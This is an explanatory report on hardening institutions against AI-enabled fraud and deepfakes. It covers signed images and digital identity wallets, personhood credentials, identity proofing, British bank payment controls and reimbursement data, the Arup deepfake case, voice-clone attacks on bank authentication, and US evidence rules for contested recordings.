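A forger can also photograph a screen that shows a fake, without tampering with the camera. Every signature will be valid, and an old picture will get a new timestamp. Developers raised this objection soon after Apple published its design, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), and Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud analysis looks for photographed screens. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* advertises a check that the subject was three-dimensional.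 This check is also a form of detection, but it looks for flatness, which better image generators don't remove.

### Showing one line of a document

Digital wallets apply signatures to people. The EU Digital Identity Wallet is a phone app for signed versions of documents such as identity cards, driving licences and education records. A shop that sells alcohol needs to know only that a customer is over 18, so the wallet has to show part of a signed document without invalidating the signature. This is called selective disclosure, and one common method works like this:

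1. The authority that issues the document attaches a random number to each entry and computes a hash of the two together.
2. It signs the list of hashes.
3. The customer's phone sends the shop the signed list, the entry "over 18" and that entry's random number.
4. The shop recomputes the hash and checks that it is on the list.

Without the random numbers, the shop could work out the hidden entries by guessing. A date of birth in the past hundred years has only about 36,500 possible values, and a computer can hash them all in well under a second. The phone also uses its own private key to sign a fresh challenge from the shop, so a thief can't use a copied document on another phone.

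Every EU country was supposed to offer a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. Only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In early December, Latvian official Gatis Ozols said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the European Commission was still working on certification requirements. The launch is now likely in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

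The wallet will be optional, which protects people who don't want one or lack the documents for it. But banks and agencies will therefore have to keep some other way of identifying people, and a fraudster can choose whichever way is weakest.

### One credential per person

A wallet can prove who someone is, while *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that proves only that its holder is a real person. The proposal assumes that AI can't pass as a person in the physical world or break strong cryptography. An issuer may give each person only one credential. Nobody should be able to trace or link a credential's uses, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

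These two requirements seem to conflict, because enforcing a limit usually means keeping track of people. Cryptographers have a way around this. In one possible design, the phone holds a secret number k, which the issuer has certified without seeing it. When the holder joins a website s, the phone computes a pseudonym

N = F(k, s)

where F is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on the same site, so the site can refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned. On other sites the pseudonym is different, and nobody can match the two. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the site that N came from a certified secret without revealing the secret or the credential.

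The limit works well against crowds of fake people. Suppose a social network accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential. Someone who wants 10,000 fake accounts needs credentials from at least 3,334 people. But a human fraudster who phones the clerk has a valid credential. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the credential doesn't verify anyone's legal identity, so it can't directly stop one person from impersonating another.

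The best-known system of this kind is World ID, which uses a device called the Orb to photograph a person's face and irises and confirm that they are a unique human. The project had announced 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. Its app became available in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but full proof of being human still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. Partners include Zoom, Docusign, Okta and Tinder (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). World has also launched tools for banks, but it named no bank as a customer. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes these tools as a mix of cryptographic credentials and liveness checks.

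*Personhood credentials* has three corresponding authors, two of whom worked at OpenAI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also co-founded World. The paper states that it does not endorse World ID.

World's tool for Zoom uses both signatures and detection. According to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026), it compares a signed face image from the Orb with a live selfie and frames from the call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the participant's video. The signature stops a fraudster from swapping the Orb image, but software still has to determine whether the selfie and the call show a living person. The badge stays on the Zoom account for 24 hours, or up to 30 days if the employer allows it, and someone who took over the account in that time might inherit it.

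### Forged enrolments

An authority has to establish who an applicant is before it signs anything. This step is called identity proofing, and online it often consists of a photo of a document and a selfie or short video. The applicant controls the camera, so the authority has to judge whether the images are genuine, which is the problem signatures were supposed to remove.

AI can already forge this evidence. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI tools could produce a realistic selfie of any person holding a supposed driving licence. That year, a reporter for 404 Media passed the identity check at the cryptocurrency exchange OKX with a picture of a fake document from a website that charged $15 and claimed to use neural networks. Nobody knows how many forged applications succeed, but in November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, told banks that their reports of suspected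 deepfakes had been rising since 2023 and that the schemes often involved forged identity documents.

Free detectors do badly here too. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) tested six detectors on more than 500,000 face-swapped images made with tools that fraudsters use. Fewer than half scored an AUC above 0.60, and the worst scored 0.50. Ordinary JPEG compression could significantly reduce performance. Both researchers work for Sumsub, an identity-checking company. The results don't show how often forged applications get past paid services, because those services can check movement and the applicant's device as well as a single picture.

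The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its enrolment rules in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), also known as SP 800-63-4. NHIMG's *NIST 800-63-4 raises the bar on digital identity assurance* distinguishes two kinds of attack that the new edition covers. In a presentation attack, the fraudster holds something false, such as a mask or a photo, in front of the camera. In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds forged video straight into the software. For the middle of NIST's three assurance levels, iProov (2025), which sells face verification, says that organisations enrolling people remotely without a live conversation must test for presentation attacks and analyse the media for signs of AI generation, so detectors are compulsory at this step.

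NIST surrounds the detectors with checks that don't depend on how anything looks. Organisations that enrol people must:

- search death records, to catch people using a dead person's identity;
- guard against collusion by their own staff, who could enrol an impostor without any forgery;
- train the staff who deal with applicants to notice signs of fraud;
- monitor how well their fraud checks work;
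- give applicants a way to contest a refusal.

NIST also recommends checking whether the applicant's phone number has recently moved to a new user or device. At its two lower levels, an organisation can verify an applicant with a code posted to a validated address, and the code can stay valid for up to 21 days within the contiguous United States. This check is out-of-band, so a better face generator won't help a fraudster collect someone else's post. NIST's guidelines cover the attacks that AI makes easier, such as impersonation with forged documents, rather than treating AI as a separate type of threat.

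Moving detection to enrolment has advantages, because most people enrol rarely and the institution can insist on a clear picture or ask the applicant to come in. But mistakes at enrolment last longer. A cloned voice that fools the clerk may cost the furniture maker one payment, whereas a forged enrolment gives the fraudster a genuine credential that passes later checks until it expires or someone revokes it.

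Fraudsters can also try again. Suppose a remote check catches 95% of forged applications, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. Requiring a visit in person raises the cost of each attempt, the c in the fraudster's sums, since twenty visits take weeks and each one risks arrest.

### Genuine credentials in the wrong hands

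A fraudster can avoid forgery by stealing, buying or renting a credential. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to emerge if websites don't limit how often people can use a credential. Workers would pass the check and hand the account to a bot, much as people already solve CAPTCHAs for bots at a fraction of a cent per puzzle.

Suppose renting a credential costs $50 (an invented figure). A propagandist who needs 10,000 of them would pay $500,000, which might be enough to end the campaign. A fraudster who hopes to take $120,000 from the furniture maker needs only one and would pay $50.

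Issuers can make credentials expire or ask holders to verify themselves again, but repeating a selfie check gives an impostor another chance to pass with a deepfake. A quick way to cancel and replace a stolen credential makes theft less rewarding, but it also makes it easier for one person to collect several. Privacy protections that stop anyone from linking a credential's uses on different sites also stop anyone from noticing that a different stranger is using it on each one.

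Even in the right hands, a signature proves only who vouches for a claim. The claim can still be false.

| | Who vouches | What a valid signature establishes | What can still be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C2PA record** | The maker of the camera or software | Nobody has changed the file since it received the signature | The scene, if someone staged it or showed it on a screen |
| **Digital wallet** | Usually a public authority | The authority issued this entry to this phone | Who is holding the phone |
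| **Personhood credential** | The issuer | The issuer accepted one enrolment | The user's stated name and intentions |

A dishonest employee with access to the timber supplier's key could likewise sign a change of account, and the clerk's software would accept it.

### Tracking and control

Digital rights groups have warned that the EU wallet's safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, as Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports. Selective disclosure alone doesn't prevent tracking. In the method described above, a customer's wallet gives every shop the same signed list of hashes, which works like a serial number. Two shops that compare records can recognise the same customer, even if neither knows the customer's name.

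Giving each phone a batch of single-use documents with fresh random numbers would stop shops from matching their records with each other, but the authority that issued the batch could still recognise the customer if the shops shared their records with it. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this too, because the shop sees proof that the signature and hashes exist but never sees them. Neither method stops websites from tracking people through their browsers or asking for a full identity document.

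Photographers have similar worries. In *c2pa*, a collection of Techdirt posts, Masnick retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary maker wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but her C2PA software asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. Those details could expose her even though she never used AI. Apple avoids part of this problem by putting the same signature on every finished Reference Image, so a viewer can't tell which phone took it. But Apple's servers process the negative first, and critics cited by InfoQ object that anonymity therefore depends on Apple's cloud.

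Cryptography also can't force an issuer to grant a credential. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could keep credentials from dissidents, and that readers might dismiss posts by people without one as disinformation. They recommend several issuers so that no single organisation controls access, but this helps only if websites accept credentials from more than one.

World ID has faced legal challenges over consent. Torpey recounts that Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had collected there because it had used its cryptocurrency to induce people to agree. The Philippine privacy regulator objected to the same incentive and ordered the project to stop, while Hong Kong's called the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". World now keeps the signed Orb image on the user's phone, and its chief product officer points to its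 open-source code. These are good answers to concerns about who holds the data, but they don't address whether people agreed freely.

Many decision points don't need a national wallet or an iris scan. The timber supplier could give the furniture maker a public key when they sign their first contract, and the clerk could use it to verify every later change of account. The supplier would still have to guard the private key, but neither company would have to enrol its staff in an identity system.

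## Banking: do changed procedures stop the losses?

Banks offer the best test of hardening because they count their losses and have changed several procedures on known dates. Britain has the fullest record. Its largest banks began checking payees' names in 2020, and since October 2024 banks have had to refund many customers who were tricked into paying fraudsters. Few of the figures separate deepfakes from other deceptions, but hardening is meant to stop both.

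### Fifteen transfers in a week

The fraud at the engineering firm Arup began in mid-January 2024, when a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. The employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside, Fortune (2024) reports. On a video conference, he saw and heard what seemed to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The fraudsters had faked everyone on the call except him, using video and audio from YouTube, police told AFP (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

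He then made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts over a week, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). He discovered the fraud only when he checked with the company. The police received a report on 29 January.

Police officer Baron Chan believed the gang had downloaded videos in advance and added AI voices, according to Tech Monitor. If so, an unexpected question might have exposed them. Arup declined to give details during the investigation but said its internal systems were not compromised, according to ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*. The fraudsters apparently did not need a stolen password because they deceived an employee who could make payments.

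| Control | Would it have stopped the transfers? | What could have defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| **Callback to a number on file** | Very likely, since checking with the company did expose the fraud | An exception for secret transactions |
| **Dual control** | Probably, if the second person had contacted the chief financial officer separately | A second approver who joined the same video call or trusted the first employee |
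| **Payee name check** | Probably not | Fraudsters who gave the account holders' real names |
| **Delay** | Some of them, depending on its length | Nobody using the time to check |
| **Limits** | A cap on total payments to new accounts would have reduced the loss | Smaller payments, if the limit applied to each one separately |

The video conference may have seemed like an out-of-band check on the suspicious message, but the fraudsters had arranged that too.

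The value of a delay depends on how soon someone discovers the fraud. Suppose the 15 transfers were equal and evenly spaced over seven days, and the employee contacted the company right after the last one. A 24-hour hold on each transfer would have saved about a seventh of the money, or HK$29 million. A 72-hour hold would have saved HK$86 million, and a seven-day hold all of it. If a bank employee had called Arup's head office during the first hold, the company might have lost nothing.

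### How callbacks fail

There is little data on how often callbacks stop fraud. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the British banking industry's count, includes only cases in which somebody lost money. If the furniture maker's clerk rings the real supplier and cancels the change of account, the report does not count the attempt.

A fraudster can defeat a callback with a SIM swap, by persuading or bribing a mobile operator to move someone's number to a new SIM card. The clerk then dials the right number and reaches the fraudster. The British fraud-prevention body Cifas recorded almost 3,000 unauthorised SIM swaps in 2024, up from 289 the year before. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping a landline or switchboard number on file as well as a manager's mobile.

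Number spoofing puts a false number on the recipient's screen but does not redirect the recipient's outgoing calls. It therefore fools a clerk only if the clerk accepts an incoming call from the "right" number as verification. An older trick exploited landlines that stayed connected when only one person hung up. The victim put the phone down, picked it up again and dialled the bank, but the fraudster was still on the line.

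Staff also make exceptions. Fraudsters who pose as executives often demand urgent payment, and the Arup message also gave a reason for secrecy. If a real chief executive can waive the callback by phone, so can anyone who successfully impersonates one. Companies can avoid this by having their bank's payment software require a second approval, which a clerk under pressure cannot skip.

### Checking the payee's name

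A payee name check tests whether a name and an account number belong together. In the British version, Confirmation of Payee, the customer enters both, and the customer's bank asks the receiving bank whether they match. The customer sees a match, a close match or a warning, but can usually pay anyway. If the furniture maker's clerk entered the timber supplier's name with the fraudster's account number, a warning would probably appear.

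The largest British banking groups introduced the check from 2020, covering about 90% of transactions on the country's two main bank transfer systems, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). An authorised push payment (APP) is a transfer that the customer makes personally. In APP fraud, a criminal deceives the customer into making one.

UK Finance's figures show a sharp difference between frauds that divert a payment and frauds in which the victim wants to pay the fraudster:

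| Type of fraud | Whom the victim meant to pay | Losses in 2020 | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Invoice or change of account** | A real supplier or tradesperson | £68.8m | £41.3m |
| **Fake chief executive** | Whoever the boss named | £4.8m | £5.6m |
| **Fake police, bank or other organisation** | The real organisation, or a "safe account" | £146.7m | £92.4m |
| **Purchase** | The fake seller | £51.1m | £118.1m |
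| **Investment** | The fake investment firm | £109.4m | £221.5m |
| **Romance or advance fee** | The fake partner, or the recipient of the fee | £40.0m | £97.6m |

Losses in the first three rows, which UK Finance classes as redirected payments, fell by 37% overall, while losses in the other three more than doubled. This is roughly what we would expect if name checks worked. A check can reveal that an account doesn't belong to the supplier, but it finds no mismatch when the victim has the fraudster's real account name. UK Finance points out that people who believe in an investment are likely to go ahead whatever the warning.

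But the figures can't isolate the effect of name checks. Comparable data begin in 2020, when the large banks were already introducing them. Banks also added other warnings and ran advertising campaigns, which UK Finance considers the likely reason for the fall in police and bank impersonation.

Invoice fraud against businesses, the type that threatens the furniture maker, fell from 1,818 cases to 1,217 over the same five years. Chief executive fraud peaked at 461 cases in 2021 and fell to 197 in 2025, even though voice cloning had become cheap and easy. This is good evidence that cloned executives have not overwhelmed British companies, but it doesn't rule out rare, very large losses. A single fraud on the scale of Arup's, worth about £20 million, would have more than tripled the 2025 losses from chief executive fraud.

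The share of APP losses from frauds that started by phone or text message also fell, from 45% in 2022 to 28% in 2025. However, the share of unknown origin rose from 4% to 24%, so the real fall may be smaller.

Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check, called Verification of Payee, since 9 October 2025. It is free and covers instant and ordinary transfers in euros. If a payment goes astray because the bank didn't carry out the check properly, the bank must refund it. Businesses may opt out when they submit many payments as one batch, but they could then miss the warning about a supplier's new account. The rule is too recent to show a clear effect on fraud losses.

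### Holding a payment

Holding a payment gives the customer time to reconsider or the bank time to investigate. Until 30 October 2024, British law required banks to complete most payments by the end of the next working day. It now lets them delay a payment for up to 72 hours beyond that limit if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

Singapore goes further. Since July 2025, its police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone they believe is about to send money to a scammer, for 30 days at a time. The power is meant for people who refuse to believe they are victims. Since October 2025, the country's major retail banks have also held or rejected transfers from accounts containing at least S$50,000 if more than half the money would leave within 24 hours.

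Singapore's scam losses were already falling before either measure. Police counted about S$456 million in the first half of 2025, roughly 13% less than a year earlier. A further fall would not prove that the holds worked unless it exceeded the existing trend.

Some of the best evidence for interrupting payments comes from British bank branches. Under a scheme called the Banking Protocol, staff who suspect a fraud call the police. UK Finance describes two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 and returned to their bank for another £15,000 while two roofers waited outside in a van. The staff called the police, who arrested the roofers. In 2025 the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls and, by the industry's own estimate, prevented £58.8 million in losses, or about £4,900 per call. The estimate doesn't show whether some customers later paid the fraudsters another way.

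Online interruptions are harder to evaluate because banks introduce them alongside other changes. One payment firm told Frontier Economics that it had added holds for risky payments, new detection software, clearer name-check messages and better monitoring of incoming money. Its fraud losses were about 50% below its forecast. The forecast may have been too high, and the firm can't tell how much each measure contributed.

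Stopping a payment before it leaves is especially useful because banks recover little afterwards. Frontier Economics found that the firms that sent the payments recovered only 16% of the money in claims eligible for reimbursement.

### When banks must pay the victim

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse many victims of APP fraud. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. They may deduct up to £100 and refuse claims from customers who were not careful enough, but not if a customer's vulnerability made it hard to avoid the fraud.

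Requiring the receiving bank to pay a share of the victim's compensation is the larger change. Fraudsters need an account to receive the money, often a mule account belonging to someone who passes it on for them. Before the rule, the bank that held this account generally didn't have to compensate the victim. Now it has a reason to find and close such accounts.

The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, so a company the size of Arup would get nothing. It also excludes international transfers and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

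Victims have recovered more of their money. The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rule, reports that firms reimbursed 88% of the money lost in eligible cases between October 2024 and March 2026 (PSR (2026)). That figure leaves out claims the firms judged ineligible. Frontier Economics used a broader measure and found that reimbursement rose from 54% to 65% of confirmed losses on domestic transfers.

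There is little sign that customers became careless because they expected a refund. The PSR found that firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. Many customers may not have known about the refund rule, since only 24% of people in a January 2025 survey had heard of it.

### How much fraud did the rule prevent?

Reimbursement can reduce fraud only by giving banks a reason to prevent it. Frontier Economics, which evaluated the rule for the regulator, found some evidence that the rule had reduced fraud. After allowing for seasonal changes, monthly losses were about 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in April to December 2023, a reduction equivalent to £73 million a year. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent.

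Much of the fall may have begun before the rule took effect. Losses in the first half of 2024 were already 18% lower than a year earlier, according to regulatory data reported by Plenitude Consulting. This could have been part of an existing trend, or banks could have been preparing for the rule, because the regulator had published the final policy in December 2023. Frontier Economics left the first nine months of 2024 out of its comparison for that reason.

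The rule applied to the whole market at once, so there were no unaffected banks to use as a comparison. Frontier Economics instead compared firms with different levels of fraud. The five that had received the most fraudulent money relative to their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%, and some made no progress. The firms with the most to lose under the rule therefore improved the most, but some of that improvement could be chance, because unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway.

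Interviews suggest that the rule mattered. At one firm, the prospect of paying refunds led the chief executive to order a review of its fraud controls. But other changes also happened in October 2024, including the new power to hold payments and an expansion of Confirmation of Payee, and the evaluation can't separate their effects from those of reimbursement.

UK Finance's figures seem to contradict this success, because they show APP losses rising 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. Part of the difference is timing. The PSR says Frontier Economics dated each fraud by when the victim sent the money, while UK Finance dates it by when the bank closed the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many claims closed in 2025 were probably for payments made before the rule. UK Finance also counts international transfers and larger businesses.

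The delay becomes a weaker explanation as time passes. APP losses rose another 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). With an 18-month delay, an investment scam in those figures would typically date from the second half of 2024, around when the rule began. Frontier Economics could count only frauds that victims reported within six months, so its estimate may miss a rise in frauds reported later.

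Some fraud has probably moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics estimates that individuals' losses through international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the increase would offset more than half of the £73 million reduction. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing steadily since spring 2023, so the rule can't be the only cause. Which?, a consumer group, points to a sharp increase in frauds between accounts at the same bank, which the reimbursement scheme doesn't cover either. These frauds cost £9.2 million in 2025, less than in 2020.

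It is harder to tell whether British controls have pushed fraudsters towards victims in other countries. Frontier Economics argues that AI and the growth of online payments would have increased British fraud without the rule, so the rule's effect would be larger than it appears, but the firm couldn't estimate by how much. The evidence makes it likely that quick domestic frauds have really fallen, but not that fraud as a whole has.

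### Replacing the voice as a password

Some banks let customers log in to telephone banking by speaking. The bank's software turns a recording of the customer into a voiceprint, a list of numbers describing the voice. On later calls, it computes a new voiceprint and accepts the caller if the two are similar enough. Voice-cloning software often works from the same kind of list, so a good clone is likely to produce a voiceprint similar to the customer's.

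In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to get past Lloyds Bank's voice authentication and into his account. The same year, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner at the University of Waterloo reported that they could fool some voice-authentication systems up to 99% of the time within six attempts, even when the systems had software to detect synthetic speech. Their success rate against Amazon's commercial system was lower, at 10% for single four-second attacks and more than 40% for attacks lasting under 30 seconds.

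British loss figures show no sign of a wave of such attacks. Telephone banking fraud fell by 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest total UK Finance has recorded. UK Finance still considers voice recognition effective, though it notes that fewer people now bank by phone. A bank may also combine the voiceprint with other checks, so a fraudster who defeats the voiceprint doesn't necessarily get access to the money.

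Banks can replace voice authentication by having the customer approve the call or payment in the bank's app. The phone signs the approval with a private key, which the customer unlocks with a PIN, face or fingerprint. A caller with a perfect voice clone still needs the phone. NIST's guidelines similarly allow biometrics only in combination with a physical device.

One-time passcodes are weaker because customers can read them out to a fraudster, which UK Finance describes as a common way to misuse stolen card details. Passcodes may still limit the damage. The average loss in remote card fraud fell from about £300 to £132 in a decade, and UK Finance attributes the fall partly to passcodes and related checks. Fraudsters responded with more attacks, and cases rose to nearly 3.2 million in 2025.

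Approval in an app doesn't protect customers who want to pay a fake investment firm. Fraudsters can also target the phone or the process of registering a new one. BioCatch, which sells fraud-prevention software, reports in UK Finance's publication that fraud involving stolen devices rose by 112% in 2025. Mobile banking fraud rose by 21% to just over 25,000 cases, although its total cost fell by 10%.

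### What authorities have asked banks to do

The November 2024 alert from the US Treasury's FinCEN dealt mainly with deepfakes in applications for new accounts. It listed warning signs such as an identity photo that looks altered, a customer who refuses multifactor authentication, and one who reports technical problems during a live video check and asks to switch to another means of communication. FinCEN also told banks to include the code FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD in their reports of suspicious activity. The code makes cases easier to count, but only those in which bank staff suspect a deepfake.

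The European Central Bank (ECB) has focused on a different threat, AI-enabled cyberattacks. On 7 July 2026 the chair of its supervisory board warned the chief executives of the large banks it supervises that AI can find software flaws and produce working attacks much faster than before (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). Banks had to submit plans by 31 October for repairing flaws more quickly, monitoring their systems and checking their suppliers' security. The ECB also wants them to replace outdated systems and prepare for intruders who get past the outer defences. To free up staff, it postponed an annual questionnaire from September to February.

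Callbacks and payment holds depend on the systems the letter asks banks to protect, since an intruder could change the phone number that staff would call. But the letter doesn't cover deepfakes or payment fraud, so it doesn't demand either procedure.

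## Courts: can existing rules of evidence absorb deepfakes?

Suppose the timber supplier sues the furniture maker over the unpaid invoice. The furniture maker says it paid into the account the supplier's finance manager gave by phone, and it offers a recording of the call. The manager denies making the call. The court must now decide whether to let a jury hear the recording.

Judges and scholars disagree about whether rules written for forged letters and doctored photographs can cope now that anyone can clone a voice.

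### How a recording reaches the jury

In a US federal court, a party that offers a recording has to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party claims. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low bar, requiring only enough evidence to support a finding that the recording is authentic. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could make that finding. If it could, the jury normally hears the recording and decides whether it is authentic after the other side has questioned the witnesses and presented its own evidence.

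One witness's testimony is often enough to get a recording admitted. Someone who was present can confirm that a video shows what happened, and someone who knows a voice can identify it. The clerk has spoken to the finance manager a few times, so the clerk's identification of the manager's voice would probably be enough.

In 2026, the defendant in *Burnley v. Valentin*, a federal case in Virginia about a settlement agreement, said that a recorded phone call was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and found the recording authenticated because a witness knew the defendant's voice. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the federal judiciary's evidence committee, objects in a memo that deepfakes can fool this kind of witness (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, May 2026 agenda book).

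Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises three scholars' broader criticism that the rules tacitly assume judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. The experiments on voices and video give little support to that assumption. Unlike listeners in an experiment, jurors can also consider evidence such as phone records and testimony, but only if somebody finds and presents it.

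### When someone just says "deepfake"

People who can't rebut a genuine recording may call it fake, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* reports that defence lawyers have begun to use this "deepfake defense". In Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025), the forensics expert Hany Farid expects such claims about police body-camera footage to have some success where people distrust the police.

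Some courts have handled deepfake claims well under existing rules. In *State v. Amyda* (2026), a man on trial in Iowa for sexual abuse argued that a video of the act might be a deepfake. The Iowa Court of Appeals upheld its admission because circumstantial evidence supported the video and the defendant offered only conjecture against it. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing over a fight with casino security in Nevada pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance footage. The police and the casino filed statements that their footage was original, and the judge watched it and found no sign of alteration. The claim failed, but defeating it required a forensic analyst's report.

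New York's highest court went the other way in *Matter of M.S.* in February 2026. The case began in family court and involved videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The judges held, four to three, that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. One party who had held them was good with technology. The furniture in the videos matched the real room, but the majority gave this little weight because fabricated videos often borrow real details. The dissenters replied that any litigant could now allege a deepfake without evidence and force the other side to hire an expert.

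The majority was right that the furniture did not prove the recording genuine, since generators can animate a single genuine photograph. But the dissenters' worry seems more serious. If a court can exclude a recording because of an unsupported suspicion, guilty people have good reason to voice one, and some victims will have no other proof.

Federal judges already have two ways to limit the liar's dividend before a jury. Rule 403 lets them exclude evidence when the risk of confusion or unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court relied on that rule to uphold a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the case. Judges can also control what lawyers argue. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a New York federal court threw out a judgment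 for the defendant because defence counsel had told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

Judges don't always use these powers. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a defendant wanted to inspect the government's wiretap equipment to show that the recordings were fabricated. A federal court in California refused, but left him free to make the argument to the jury. Amyda, too, told his jury that the video was fake without offering anything to support it.

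### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

The evidence committee has drafted a new Rule 901(c) for disputes like these. It has two main steps:

1. The challenger must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part.
2. If the challenger does so, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

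The challenger must also give the other side reasonable notice before trial, unless the court orders otherwise.

The first step mostly codifies what the Iowa court did without it, while the second changes more. If a judge puts the chance that a recording is genuine at 40%, but thinks reasonable jurors could put it above half, the jury hears the recording under Rule 901(a). The judge excludes it under Rule 901(c) once the challenger has offered actual evidence of fabrication.

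Under the draft, a witness who recognises the voice would no longer ordinarily be enough. Suppose the clerk does as well as the students who identified a clone of their professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time, and so vouches for 63% of clones. Suppose the clerk also vouches for 95% of genuine recordings (an invented figure). The clerk's testimony then multiplies the odds that the recording is genuine by 0.95/0.63, or about 1.5. If those odds were already 1 to 2 because of the supplier's phone records, they rise to about 1.5 to 2, a 43% chance. The furniture maker would need further evidence, such as the original file from its phone system or the phone company's record of where the call came from.

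If the judge admits the recording, the supplier can still tell the jury that it is fake. Furman, who chairs the committee, compares this to a disputed confession, where the judge first decides whether to admit it and the defendant may still argue to the jury that the police coerced it.

The hardest question is how much evidence the challenger should need. At the committee's May meeting, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could meet the first step if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra answered that there are clues outside the picture, such as which device a file came from and whether it fits among the genuine files around it. An article by the forensic examiner Lars Daniel, which Capra's memo reproduces, explains that a real photo on a phone sits among thousands of others, with matching timestamps and system logs. A screenshot of a threatening message is suspect if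 the phone's message database and backups contain no such message. This proof doesn't depend on a detector, but the challenger needs access to the device, which may belong to the person who made the fake.

Furman worried instead that the first step might be too easy. A defendant could sign a sworn statement that he isn't the man in the video, which might be enough to shift the burden to the government. Capra thought a judge would still have to find the statement sufficient. If a sworn denial is enough, the first step stops only liars who fear a perjury charge. But if judges require more, an innocent person whose only evidence is a truthful denial can't trigger the stricter test.

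Federal judges may well lean towards leniency when deciding whether to look into a claim that evidence is a deepfake. In a survey for the committee, 679 judges who had never faced such a claim described what they would require first. About 42% wanted some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, another 35% would accept a reasoned argument, and only 3% wanted an expert.

The Justice Department opposed publishing the draft. Shapiro said that a special rule could encourage defendants to raise deepfake claims, perhaps at the last minute, forcing prosecutors to find an expert in the middle of a trial. She also doubted that judges would enforce the notice requirement against criminal defendants, who don't like to reveal their strategy. Another member of the committee pointed out that offering fabricated evidence is already a crime. That should deter many people, but not a litigant who sincerely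 believes that a fake made by someone else is real.

### Rival proposals

Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist, propose nearly the same first step but a different second one. According to NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025), once a challenger shows that a jury could reasonably find that an item was fabricated with AI, the party offering it would have to show that its "probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect" on the challenger. Probative value is how much an item helps to prove something.

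In a 2023 article, *Deepfakes on Trial*, Rebecca Delfino proposed that the judge alone should decide whether audiovisual evidence is authentic, and should then instruct the jury to accept that decision.

| | What the challenger must show first | What the proponent must show | Who decides on authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule 901(a), in force** | Nothing | Enough for a reasonable jury to find the item authentic | The jury |
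| **Draft Rule 901(c)** | Enough for a reasonable jury to find AI fabrication | More likely than not authentic | The judge, then the jury if the judge admits the item |
| **Grimm and Grossman** | Enough for a reasonable jury to find AI fabrication or alteration | Value as proof outweighs prejudice | The judge weighs the risk, then the jury decides |
| **Delfino (2023)** | Nothing | Authenticity, to the judge's satisfaction | The judge |

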